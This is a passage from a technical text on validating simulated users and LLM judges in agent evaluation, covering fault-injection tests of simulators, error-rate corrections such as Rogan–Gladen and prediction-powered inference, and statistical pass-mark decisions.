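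Such a simulator can still get the behaviour of the whole population wrong. Suppose 60% of customers give their order number when asked and 40% do not have it to hand. A simulator that always gives the number matches the real customer 60% of the time. One that gives it at random 60% of the time has the right behaviour overall but matches only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. A company that chose by matching messages would pick the first simulator. Pietquin and Hastie point out that measures of this kind also penalise a simulator for producing conversations that are not in the records.

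Population tests, which make up most parts of the User-Sim Index, compare how often people and simulators ask questions, complain or write short messages. If the frequencies match, an agent under test probably faces a normal mix of behaviour. However, the mix might hardly change even if every simulated customer had a different shopping list from the person it represents.

Tests of individual users detect this by checking whether each simulated customer has the same goal as a particular person, keeps to the same conditions and judges the agent's work by the same standards. A good result is evidence that an agent which satisfies the simulated customer has done what the real one asked for, but it does not show that the agent would succeed equally often with both. For example, a simulated Mr Rossi could ask for the right keyboard and thermostat and insist on both, but name them together in his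 first message. That might make the agent's task easier than it would be with a customer who mentioned them one at a time.

Other tests compare agents' success rates directly, either overall or by difficulty, as the outcome calibration error does. In 2008 the dialogue researcher Jason Williams proposed comparing all the scores that a system earns in conversations with people and with simulated users, arguing that a simulation exists to predict performance with a given population. A close match supports using a pass mark for the agents, tasks and customers in the comparison, but it does not guarantee that the simulation ranks the agents correctly. For example, agents D and E might have success rates of 0.75 and 0.85 with people but 0.81 and 0.79 in simulation. Each simulated rate would be within 0.06 of the rate with people, and their average would be exactly right, but D would rank above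 E. At a pass mark of 0.80, the company would release D and reject E, the better agent.

If a simulator ranks agents in the same order as people do, it supports a choice between those agents but not a verdict at a fixed pass mark, as the lenient and harsh simulators show. A simulator can also succeed at a later level of validation without succeeding at the earlier ones, because two sets of conversations can have the same completion rate and still be quite different, as Pietquin and Hastie observe.

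### A deliberately unhelpful shop assistant

A simulator built from past conversations may be realistic only with the agents that took part in them. Companies mostly want to test new agents, so they need to know how a simulated user reacts to something unfamiliar. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this called counterfactual validation. The researchers built two clothes-shopping assistants, a helpful one and one that misread keywords and used a deliberately worsened search tool. Participants got one at random, without knowing that there were two, and later reported how satisfied and frustrated they had felt at each turn. The study collected over 4,000 conversations.

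In Google's summary of the study, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe tests of three simulated users based on Gemini models. One had only a prompt, one also received examples from similar real conversations, and one had further training on real conversations. For the counterfactual test, the human examples came only from conversations with the helpful assistant. Each simulated user then held 300 conversations with each assistant.

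The prompted simulated user stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two simulated users became more frustrated and rejected more of its suggestions, as people had, even though they had no examples of conversations with that assistant. A classifier still identified nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, partly because their grammar was flawless and their turn-taking too predictable.

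When simulated users help decide whether an agent passes, unrealistic patience is probably a worse fault than flawless grammar. A simulated customer who never gives up lets a poor agent keep trying, which can turn failures into successes. However, the test covers only one very bad assistant, and a simulated user that becomes frustrated with it could still miss smaller faults. The people in the comparison may also have been unusually patient, because they were paid contractors and Google had told them the prototype they were using might perform poorly.

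### Ten deliberate faults

Researchers can test validation methods by deliberately damaging a simulated user and checking whether its scores fall. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using records of people working with agents to make things such as web apps, games and images. (This is a different Zhou from the one who led the study with 451 people.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and wrote a profile of the user, covering their goals, firm requirements, writing style and what would satisfy them. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, starting from the same opening message and files. For each session, the researchers ran a normal replay and other replays with a fault added to the simulated user.

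The researchers applied three existing sets of measures, taken from *SimulatorArena* by Dou and colleagues, VISTA (a toolkit for simulating users) and SWE-Together (a test of coding agents). A set detected a fault if at least one of its measures was reliably lower for the faulty replays than for the normal ones.

| What the faulty user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
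| Excuses the errors of one favoured agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | caught | caught | caught |
| Approves broken or incomplete work | caught | missed | missed |
| Stops after about half the real number of messages | missed | missed | caught |
| States every requirement in the first two messages | caught | caught | caught |
| Pursues a plausible but different goal | missed | caught | missed |
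| Forgets firm requirements | missed | missed | caught |
| Writes in a contrasting style | caught | missed | caught |
| Diagnoses and fixes the agent's mistakes | caught | caught | caught |
| Changes language after the opening message | caught | caught | missed |
| Total caught | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Together, the three sets detected every fault except favouritism. Favouritism matters a great deal to a company comparing agents because it helps one agent and not the others.

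One measure in a set can also penalise a fault that the set as a whole rewards. When simulated users approved broken work, SimulatorArena's measure of writing style fell by 0.10 points, but its rating of the interaction rose by 1.02. SWE-Together counts corrections and signs of frustration, and treats fewer as better. That makes sense for judging an agent, since users of a good agent have less to complain about, but it also rewards a simulated user that fails to complain when it should. VISTA's measures check whether the simulated user is consistent with its profile, goal and knowledge, and one that accepts everything probably has fewer chances to contradict them.

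As a result, on all three sets, the users that approved broken work had the higher combined score in 63% to 71% of pairs, counting ties as half. Averaging over many sessions made this mistake more likely. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared all-normal groups of replays with all-faulty ones, the faulty groups almost always had the higher combined score. A company choosing a simulated user by any of these scores would have picked the one that approves bad work, and could then have released agents that produce it.

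### A suite with three levels

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore built a suite of their own. At the level of agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each user message after the first as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the agent's work. An agent's satisfaction score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions + stops),

where a stop is the user ending the session. The suite compares the agents' order by this score with a reference order. At the population level, it compares the mix of message types, the length and form of conversations, how reactions change after an agent makes an error, and how much of the information comes from the user. At the individual level, it checks each user's goal, requirements, style and standards of judgement.

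This suite caught all ten faults, which no single level could do alone. Favouritism caused a small but reliable drop of 0.04 in Kendall's correlation with the reference order, but did not reliably lower the population or individual scores. The mix of message types exposed users who approved broken work and users who stated everything at the start. The individual comparison detected users with a different goal, but the population scores did not, because these users still made requests and reported problems in much the usual way.

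Stopping early raised the population score because the normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people did, so shorter conversations were closer to realistic lengths. The fault was detectable only at the individual level, through requirements that the users had not pursued. Even there, the normal replay scored higher in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half.

Catching all ten faults is less impressive than it sounds, because the same team chose the faults and designed the suite, partly in response to failures it had already seen. The suite is also much better at detecting a fault across a large group of conversations than at identifying individual bad ones. When its best measure was set to let through 5% of the replays with individual-level faults, it rejected 90% of the normal replays. People shown two replays picked the faulty one only 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as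 half correct, so reading a sample of transcripts is a weak safeguard against these faults.

The team then used the suite to compare six simulated users on 351 other real sessions, from 348 people writing in 23 languages. Each level has a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three.

| Simulated user | Order of agents | Population | Individuals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
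| Profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulated user came first at every level, apparently because each level requires something different. Terra followed the individual profiles most closely, but it put code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users. In one case it told the agent which function calls to fix, whereas the real user had only described the problem. To rank agents correctly, a simulated user must also respond to the quality of the agents' work. In one pair of normal replays, the user wanted a logo and a banner. One agent made the image files and the other supplied only prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results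 "perfect".

MIMESIS came last overall, although it had the lowest reported outcome calibration error on shopping and airline tasks. It may have been at a disadvantage here because it received only the agent's text and a goal taken from the profile. Even so, its result is a reason not to assume that a simulator validated on one kind of task is valid for another.

A simulated user can have the best overall score without being the best for ranking agents. The ranking from SimulatorArena's simulated user had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the reference order, compared with 0.44 for the ranking from Sonnet 5's. With nine agents, this means they put 30 and 26 of the 36 pairs of agents in the correct order, a difference of only four pairs.

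The reference order comes from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the users' reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions. If it tends to mislabel a certain kind of reply as acceptance, the same error can affect both orders and make them agree more than they should. The labels also record whether users approved of the work, and real users sometimes approve of work that is wrong.

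The suite can show that a simulated user is fit for ranking agents, but it does not test whether the agents' scores are at the right level, which matters for a pass mark. Before comparing the sizes of the gaps between agents, the suite rescales the simulated and real scores to have the same mean and spread, so adding 0.2 to every agent's simulated satisfaction score would leave the agent-level result unchanged.

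### A minimum level of agreement

Unlike that suite, Caban's minimum of 0.70 for ICC(A,1) concerns absolute scores. It is slightly above 0.67, which the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff gave as the lowest agreement between human coders that supports even tentative conclusions. Caban argues that simulated users should meet at least the standard set for people. For raters whose scores are used to decide whether to deploy a system, Caban asks for agreement of 0.80. There seems to be no reason to hold the simulated user in the same decision to a lower standard.

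In the five-agent example, both simulators fall short of the rule's 0.70 threshold, the lenient one with a coefficient of 0.69 and the harsh one with 0.65. With only five agents, a shortfall of 0.01 is far too small to mean anything. Each simulator gives one wrong verdict, so rejecting both is sensible if the company would otherwise use their scores without correction. But two more invented simulators show that the rule does not reliably separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

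| Agent | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ICC(A,1) | | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Wrong verdicts at 0.80 | | 1 | 0 |

Simulator X scores four agents exactly right but scores D 0.06 too high, which is enough to pass it when it should fail. Simulator Y greatly overstates the scores of A and B but keeps them below the pass mark, so all five of its verdicts are right. Any cut-off for the coefficient that accepts Y also accepts X. A stricter cut-off makes large errors less likely, but no cut-off below 1 can guarantee correct verdicts at a particular pass mark, because the coefficient depends on all the agents' scores and not on where the mark is. The company needs to know how large the errors are for agents close to 0.80.

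Caban also recommends testing at least 50 matched tasks with people. If an agent succeeded on 80% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about ±11 percentage points. The tests with people would therefore leave it unclear whether the agent met the pass mark, however well the simulator agreed with them.

The second part of Caban's proposal combines errors from different stages of an evaluation. Its formula is

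V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃,

where V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability of interest, V₂ is the ICC(A,1) between simulated and real success rates, and V₃ is the judge's agreement with an independent standard. If these were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the total could be at most 0.42. Caban advises against relying on a score for important decisions without independent validation if the product is 0.50 or less, and recommends redesigning the whole evaluation if it is 0.30 or less.

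Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a proved theorem. Errors at several stages can build up, but they can also cancel. If a lenient simulated user raised an agent's success rate by 0.13 and a strict judge lowered it by the same amount, the final rate would be correct even though both V₂ and V₃ were below 1. The formula also multiplies quantities of different kinds, and one of them, the ICC, depends on how much the agents in the study differ. Caban assumes that the stages fail independently and warns that the bound will be too optimistic if models from one company generate the tasks, play the users and judge the results.

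Caban's figures for τ-bench show how much the product depends on its inputs. V₁ is 0.62, which is 1 minus the silent agent's pass rate on the airline tasks. V₂ is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English, but this is 1 minus their outcome calibration error on retail tasks, not an intraclass correlation. The product of the two is 0.55, close to the threshold for avoiding important decisions. But the silent agent passes only 6% of retail tasks, so using retail figures for both would give 0.94 × 0.88, or 0.83. Caban leaves V₃ blank because a fixed database check has no second rater to compare it with, and so does not calculate a total for τ-bench. Even a complete product would not show whether the benchmark's success rates were too high or too low, which the company would need to know to correct them.

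## Correcting simulated scores with a sample of human results

Suppose an agent scores 0.82 in simulation against a pass mark of 0.80, and the company suspects that the score is too high. The company needs to know how much to subtract before it can decide whether the agent passes. It can use a sample of human results to estimate this, either by measuring the judge's mistakes or by comparing whole simulated results with human ones.

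### A judge with known error rates

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. Its *sensitivity* is the share of successful conversations that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of failed conversations that it fails. The rate of agreement with people alone is not enough. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of conversations can still report a success rate ten points too high or too low if all its mistakes are of one kind.

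The judge passes some successes and, by mistake, some failures, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, an observed rate of 0.82 becomes (0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.55, or about 0.76, and the agent misses the pass mark. We can check this with 100 conversations, of which 76 succeeded. The judge passes about 72 of the successes and 10 of the 24 failures, for a total of 82.

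The company could instead adjust the pass mark and keep the scores as they are. An agent with a true rate of 0.80 would get 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.84 from this judge, so 0.84 is the right pass mark for the judge's scores. The judge's scores are too high for agents with a true rate below 0.89, where its two kinds of mistake cancel out, and too low for agents above that rate.

The denominator, 0.55, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. With a J of 0.55, a rise of one point in the true rate raises the judge's score by only 0.55 of a point. The correction reverses this by dividing by 0.55, which also multiplies any error in the score by about 1.8.

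### When the error rates are estimates

In practice the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people check some conversations that the judge has scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the correction to language-model judges and give an interval that allows for this. If the judge scored n conversations, and the human check covered m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

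[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²,

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity.

Suppose the judge scored 2,000 conversations and people checked 200 others, finding 150 successes and 50 failures. The standard error is then 0.042, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.85. Half of the variance comes from estimating the specificity from only 50 failures. Scoring an unlimited number of conversations with the judge would reduce the standard error only to 0.039. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of human checks between successes and failures. Under their rule, the split here would be about 123 successes and 77 failures, which would reduce the standard error only to 0.040.

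The correction can fail when fewer cases are checked. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied it to the difference between two experimental conditions, using 48 checked cases for each. The correction reduced the difference from 0.113 to 0.032, and the corrected interval included zero. The difference was 0.070 according to the study's main rater, a language model. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had to estimate the specificity for one film catalogue from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

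The people who checked those 200 conversations found that 150 had succeeded, which by itself gives an estimated success rate of 0.75, with a standard error of 0.031. The company would have done better to use this estimate and ignore the judge than to use the correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for an agent with a true success rate of 0.80, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least 0.89 for the correction to beat the human verdicts alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

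In the Chatbot Arena tests, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, which is too wide to separate agents C, D and E reliably.

### Two different repairs

Correcting a judge improves the scoring of existing conversations. If those conversations were with a simulated user, the corrected 0.76 is still the agent's success rate with that simulated user. Human reviewers can find a failed exchange that the judge missed, but they cannot tell from the transcripts how a real customer would have answered the agent's second question, or whether the customer would have mentioned the thermostat at the start.

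Even a perfect judge would not fix this second problem. In the study with 451 people, the same database check scored the human and the simulated conversations, so there were no judge errors to correct. The agent still scored up to 14 points higher with simulated users.

To separate judging conversations from holding them, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the chatbots both from participants' conversations and from its own. The first task is easier, but it requires human conversations that a developer does not yet have for a new agent.

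To correct for the simulated user, the company needs some people to use the agent. It can then compare their results with simulated results on the same tasks.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed *prediction-powered inference*, a general way of making this comparison that combines many predictions with a small number of true results. To estimate a success rate, it averages the predictions, then adds the average of the true result minus the prediction across the cases that have both.

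Suppose the agent succeeds on 82% of 2,000 tasks in simulation. For another 200 tasks, the company has both a simulated result and a properly checked result from a conversation with a person. On those 200 tasks, the agent's success rate is 9 percentage points lower with people than in simulation, so the company subtracts 9 points from 82% and estimates a success rate of 73% with people.

If the 0.82 is the score from the judge in the earlier example, this correction accounts for both the judge and the simulated user. Correcting for the judge alone would lower the score to 0.76, and the remaining three points of the correction would be due to the simulated user. However, samples of this size are too small to estimate either part to within three points.

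The variance of the estimate is

Var(S)/N + Var(H − S)/n,

where S is a simulated result and H a human one, each 0 or 1, N is the number of simulated tasks and n the number of paired ones. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/2,000 + 0.25/200), or 0.036. The 95% interval is about 0.66 to 0.80.

The 200 human results alone also give 0.73, with a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27/200), or 0.031. Adding 2,000 simulated conversations has therefore made the estimate less precise. These are possible results for the 200 paired tasks:

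| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human success | 129 | 17 | 146 |
| Human failure | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The simulated and human results differ on 52 tasks. They would differ on about 71 if they were unrelated, so the simulation only weakly predicts which tasks will fail with people. Subtracting its results from the human ones mostly adds noise.

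The condition for a saving follows from the formula. Expanding Var(H − S) and comparing the total with Var(H)/n shows that prediction-powered inference beats the human results alone only if

2 × Cov(H, S) > (1 + n/N) × Var(S).

Here the covariance is 0.046, so the left side is 0.093 and the right side is 0.162. With the same success rates, the company would gain only if the two results differed on no more than 38 of the 200 tasks. The 9-point gap does not matter in itself, so a simulator that was far too lenient but failed on much the same tasks as people would be more useful than one with the right average whose failures were unrelated to the human ones.

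### Tuning the weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, remove the risk of doing worse by giving the simulated results an adjustable weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the N tasks − simulated average on the n paired tasks).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. The best weight is

λ = Cov(H, S) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(S)].

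Together with the condition above, this means that the original method helps only when the best weight is more than one half. In the example, the best weight is 0.29, and using it gives the tuned method a standard error of 0.030, slightly lower than that of the human results alone. Because the company estimates the weight from its own data, "never worse" is guaranteed only for large samples.

The gain is the same as from having people try about 14 more tasks, which would take just over two hours at the pace of the participants in the earlier retail study. The 2,200 simulated conversations would cost about $320 at the prices the developers of τ²-bench paid.

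Tuning can help much more with a judge. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and the same 200 checked conversations, the tuned estimate has a standard error of 0.025, compared with 0.031 for the human verdicts alone and 0.042 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge's verdicts do add information, but the Rogan–Gladen correction wastes it by using the human verdicts only to measure the judge's accuracy. The tuned method is normally the better choice for a company that has human-checked conversations from the agent it is testing.

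### How much human work a judge can save

With an unlimited supply of simulated results, the tuned method makes each human result worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human results, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the true and the cheap result. For the simulated user in the table, ρ is 0.27 and the factor is 1.08. To halve the human work, the correlation would have to be 0.71. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail results, no other unbiased method can do better from the same data.

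Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the agent they assess, meaning that they agree with the truth no more often than the agent succeeds. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so it can reduce the number of human results needed by at most half. If an agent succeeds 85% of the time, a judge that passed every conversation would be right 85% of the time but provide no information. Another judge with 85% agreement may be more informative, but it still makes as many mistakes as the agent has failures.

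In practice the savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues had leading 2024 models judge one another's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but did not raise the factor above two for the strongest model tested.

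The maximum factor doubles to four if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the agent. This is possible when checking a task is much easier than doing it. For instance, the judge may see the required database changes, which the agent must work out from a conversation. A company might also train a specialised evaluator.

The proof does not depend on how the automated result is produced, so it also applies to results with simulated users, where there is less reason to expect an exception. CUE, which writes instructions for simulated users from real conversations, was only a little better than chance at predicting which people's conversations would fail. A simulator that predicts failures this poorly can reduce the human testing needed for the same agent only slightly, even if its average score is correct. A company can reduce it further only by reusing human data from earlier agents.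 The proof's limit does not cover this because reuse depends on an additional assumption.

### The pass decision as a one-sided test

An estimate above 0.80 is not enough for a pass if the company wants to be confident that the agent meets the mark. It can state the decision as a test of the hypothesis that the true success rate is 0.80 or lower, and pass the agent only if the data would be unlikely under that hypothesis. The test is one-sided because only evidence of a rate above the mark counts towards a pass. At the usual 5% level, the rule is

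estimate > 0.80 + 1.645 × standard error.

The tuned estimate of 0.73 is too low for the agent to pass. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.73 + 1.645 × 0.030 = 0.78, which is also below the pass mark, so the company can conclude that the agent falls short. With an estimate of 0.82 and the same standard error, the company could not conclude either that the agent meets the pass mark or that it falls short.

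*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test for an imperfect judge. The paper's rule sets a maximum failure rate. Restated in terms of success, the rule starts from the adjusted pass mark of 0.84 and raises it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's score, sensitivity and specificity. The fewer conversations people have checked, the higher the judge's score must be for the agent to pass.

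The table compares this test with the alternatives for an agent that should pass, since its true success rate is 0.85. The judge has the same error rates as before and scores 2,000 conversations. People check 200 other conversations, of which about 170 are successes.

| Basis of the decision | Rate needed to pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 0.847 | 55% |
| Judge's score, error rates estimated from the human verdicts | 0.879 | 31% |
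| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 0.838 | 71% |
| Judge's score, error rates known exactly | 0.853 | 97% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the company knows the judge's error rates or has to estimate them. Feng and colleagues call this the "oracle gap". They found the same pattern in experiments with toxic comments and with a chatbot's unsafe answers. Prediction-powered methods usually passed more of the models that deserved to pass than Feng and colleagues' own test did, and no practical method did as well as a test that used the judge's known error rates. Feng and colleagues still favour modelling the judge explicitly, because its sensitivity and specificity show what kind of mistake it makes and whether a different judge would be worth using.

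Their test works better than using the human verdicts alone only if J is large enough. For this agent, J² would have to exceed about 0.8, but the judge's J² is 0.30. The judge would mainly need to get better at recognising failures.

Feng and colleagues' theorem allows the chance of a wrong pass to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, which is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee described in their abstract. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when the human sample is tiny or failures are rare. They also warn against choosing the judge with the same human verdicts later used to measure its errors, since the chosen judge will tend to look better than it is. Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If a company tests 20 versions of an agent that are all exactly at the pass mark, it should expect one to pass by luck.

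As with any correction to a judge's scores, the test result applies only to the kind of conversation that people checked. If they checked simulated conversations, an agent can pass at the 5% significance level and still fail more than one in five real customers.

### Whether a correction carries over to a new agent

So far the human results have come from the agent under test. A company that tests a new version every week would rather measure the correction once and reuse it. Lee and colleagues set out what each method assumes in that case. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average gap between true and simulated results stays the same from version to version. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, even if the success rate changes.

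The second assumption is weaker in one useful respect, because it allows the success rate to differ between agents. The judge in the example overstates the success rate by 0.058 for an agent with a true rate of 0.76, but by only 0.018 for one with a true rate of 0.85. If the company measured the gap on the first agent and subtracted it from the second agent's score, it would get 0.81, which is four percentage points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.85, because the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. When Lee and colleagues varied the success rate in the human sample and kept the judge's behaviour fixed, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased.

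A new agent may also change how often the judge is wrong. A stronger agent probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, and its remaining failures may look like Mr Rossi's T-shirt order, where everything seemed to go well. Suppose such an agent has a true rate of 0.76, but the judge's specificity for it is only 0.30. The judge passes 89% of its conversations, and the old correction leaves the figure at 0.89. The company would release the agent because that figure is comfortably above its threshold.

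This happens with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large, as the judge, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, mainly because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong ones. Gemma was in fact more accurate by 0.048. These are the estimates of its lead:

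| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate correction for each | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate human data for each | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Sharing one correction made the error much worse and left the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. Separate corrections avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only the tuned method put the right model ahead, but its interval narrowly missed the true value.

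Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reusing a correction only if the values are close. This check needs human data for the new model, which reduces the expected saving, and passing it doesn't guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the two values of J were not detectably different, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a lead of 0.089 for Qwen.

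Analysts can let the error rates vary between groups of responses, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does, but they then need human data for each group. Many instead assume that the rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's sensitivity and specificity on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, then used them to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs. Its intervals account for the small sample, but, as the paper acknowledges, the correction assumes that the rates are the same across all the pairs.

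### A correction that failed on new data

Bodhwani and colleagues tried two ways to improve their evaluation, and neither worked on data left out of the fitting. Correcting for each customer personality, using human ratings, raised the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting, but the correlation was only 0.68 on personalities left out. Combining the four judges' ratings did worse than the best single judge on agents left out of the fitting.

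The conclusion that recalibration does not transfer is broader than the tests support. Both results concern the ranking of the agents, so they do not show whether a correction to the success rate would have transferred. The first correction failed with new personalities, not new agents, and with only six personalities a fall from 0.71 to 0.68 could easily be chance. The human ratings may also have come from the panel that rated how it felt to be served, in which case they were the wrong ones to use, because they had no useful relation to success. The result does clearly show that the improvement from 0.71 to 0.80 was an artefact of fitting and testing on the same data. Any company that reports how well a correction works should test it on agents or customers that were not used to fit it.

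In the same study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer lowered the mean reward by 11 points, so a correction fitted to the first simulator would have been wrong by that much for the second. Among the conversations the judge accepted, the share that had failed also rose, from 43.6% to 66.7%. The lower success rate accounts for much of this rise, since the share would have reached about 58% even with the same sensitivity and specificity. The rest may be chance, as there were only 216 conversations with each simulator, or the judge may have become more likely to accept a failure.

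When the simulator changes, the company can keep its human results for the same agent and tasks and rerun only the simulation, as with anchor agents. Human verdicts on old simulated transcripts are harder to reuse, because the new simulator produces different transcripts and perhaps different failures.

If the customers change, the human results no longer represent them. In the four-country study, a correction fitted to speakers of Standard American English would have set scores about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Running more simulations or improving the judge would not have revealed the error.

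A company that updates its agent often may be able to test only whether each new version is no worse than the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) does this for models by running both versions on the same inputs and collecting human labels only where their outputs differ. A judge can help choose which differences to label, but the guarantee does not depend on the judge's accuracy, so a bad judge wastes labels but does not make false passes more frequent. If the old version passed comfortably when tested with people, showing that the new one is no worse would be enough to pass it too. The method suits short answers better than long conversations, because two versions of a customer-service agent will seldom produce the same conversation, and a real customer can have only one of the two.

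Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating their audit whenever the judge, the simulator or the range of candidate agents changes, or when the candidates are nearly equal, rather than on fixed dates. It is sensible to collect new human data at those times too, and also when the customers change. The audit cannot replace that data, because they have not tested it with live customers.

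## Pass marks for dangerous capabilities

The company's pass mark of 0.80 is for an ability it wants its agent to have. AI developers also set marks for abilities they hope a model lacks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These marks are called capability thresholds. If a developer finds that a model has reached one, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Simulated people and automated graders also provide some of the evidence for these decisions, but their errors have different consequences here.

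### How examiners justify a pass mark

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished norm-referenced tests, which compare candidates with one another, from criterion-referenced tests, which compare each candidate with a standard of performance. A university with ten places to fill can use a norm-referenced test, but a driving test has to be criterion-referenced because even the best candidate that day may be unsafe. Ranking agents A to E is norm-referenced, while comparing each agent's score with 0.80 is criterion-referenced.

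In 1971, William Angoff, a specialist in educational measurement, described a common way of setting the standard. Each member of an expert panel pictures a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the estimates, averaged over the panel. If the estimates for four questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the mark is 2.6 out of 4. The company could ask experienced customer-service staff to do this for the 115 retail tasks. But their estimates would be about real customers, so the company would still have to find the equivalent score with simulated customers.

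The contrasting-groups method, which Michael Zieky and Samuel Livingston set out in 1977, starts from candidates whose competence judges already know from other evidence. Suppose the company has live records for 40 earlier agents, of which 20 were acceptable and 20 were not, and runs them all with simulated users. These are the results for three possible marks:

| Simulated pass mark | Unacceptable agents that pass | Acceptable agents that fail | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, false pass costs 5 |
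|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 31 |
| 0.88 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

If the two errors are equally bad, 0.88 is the best of the three marks. If releasing a bad agent is five times as bad as rejecting a good one, 0.92 is best. The method uses simulated scores directly, so it accounts for any general leniency in the simulator, as anchors do. It relies on about half of future candidates being acceptable, as in this group.

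Language models have done poorly at grading against a fixed pass mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested them on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, with a pass mark of 600 points. The most severe of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced this share to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed another 16%. It still misjudged 26% of the essays, and most of its errors were now wrongful passes. On a second collection of essays, the share of wrongful fails ranged from 11% to 86% for uncorrected models, compared with 4% for a trained human marker.

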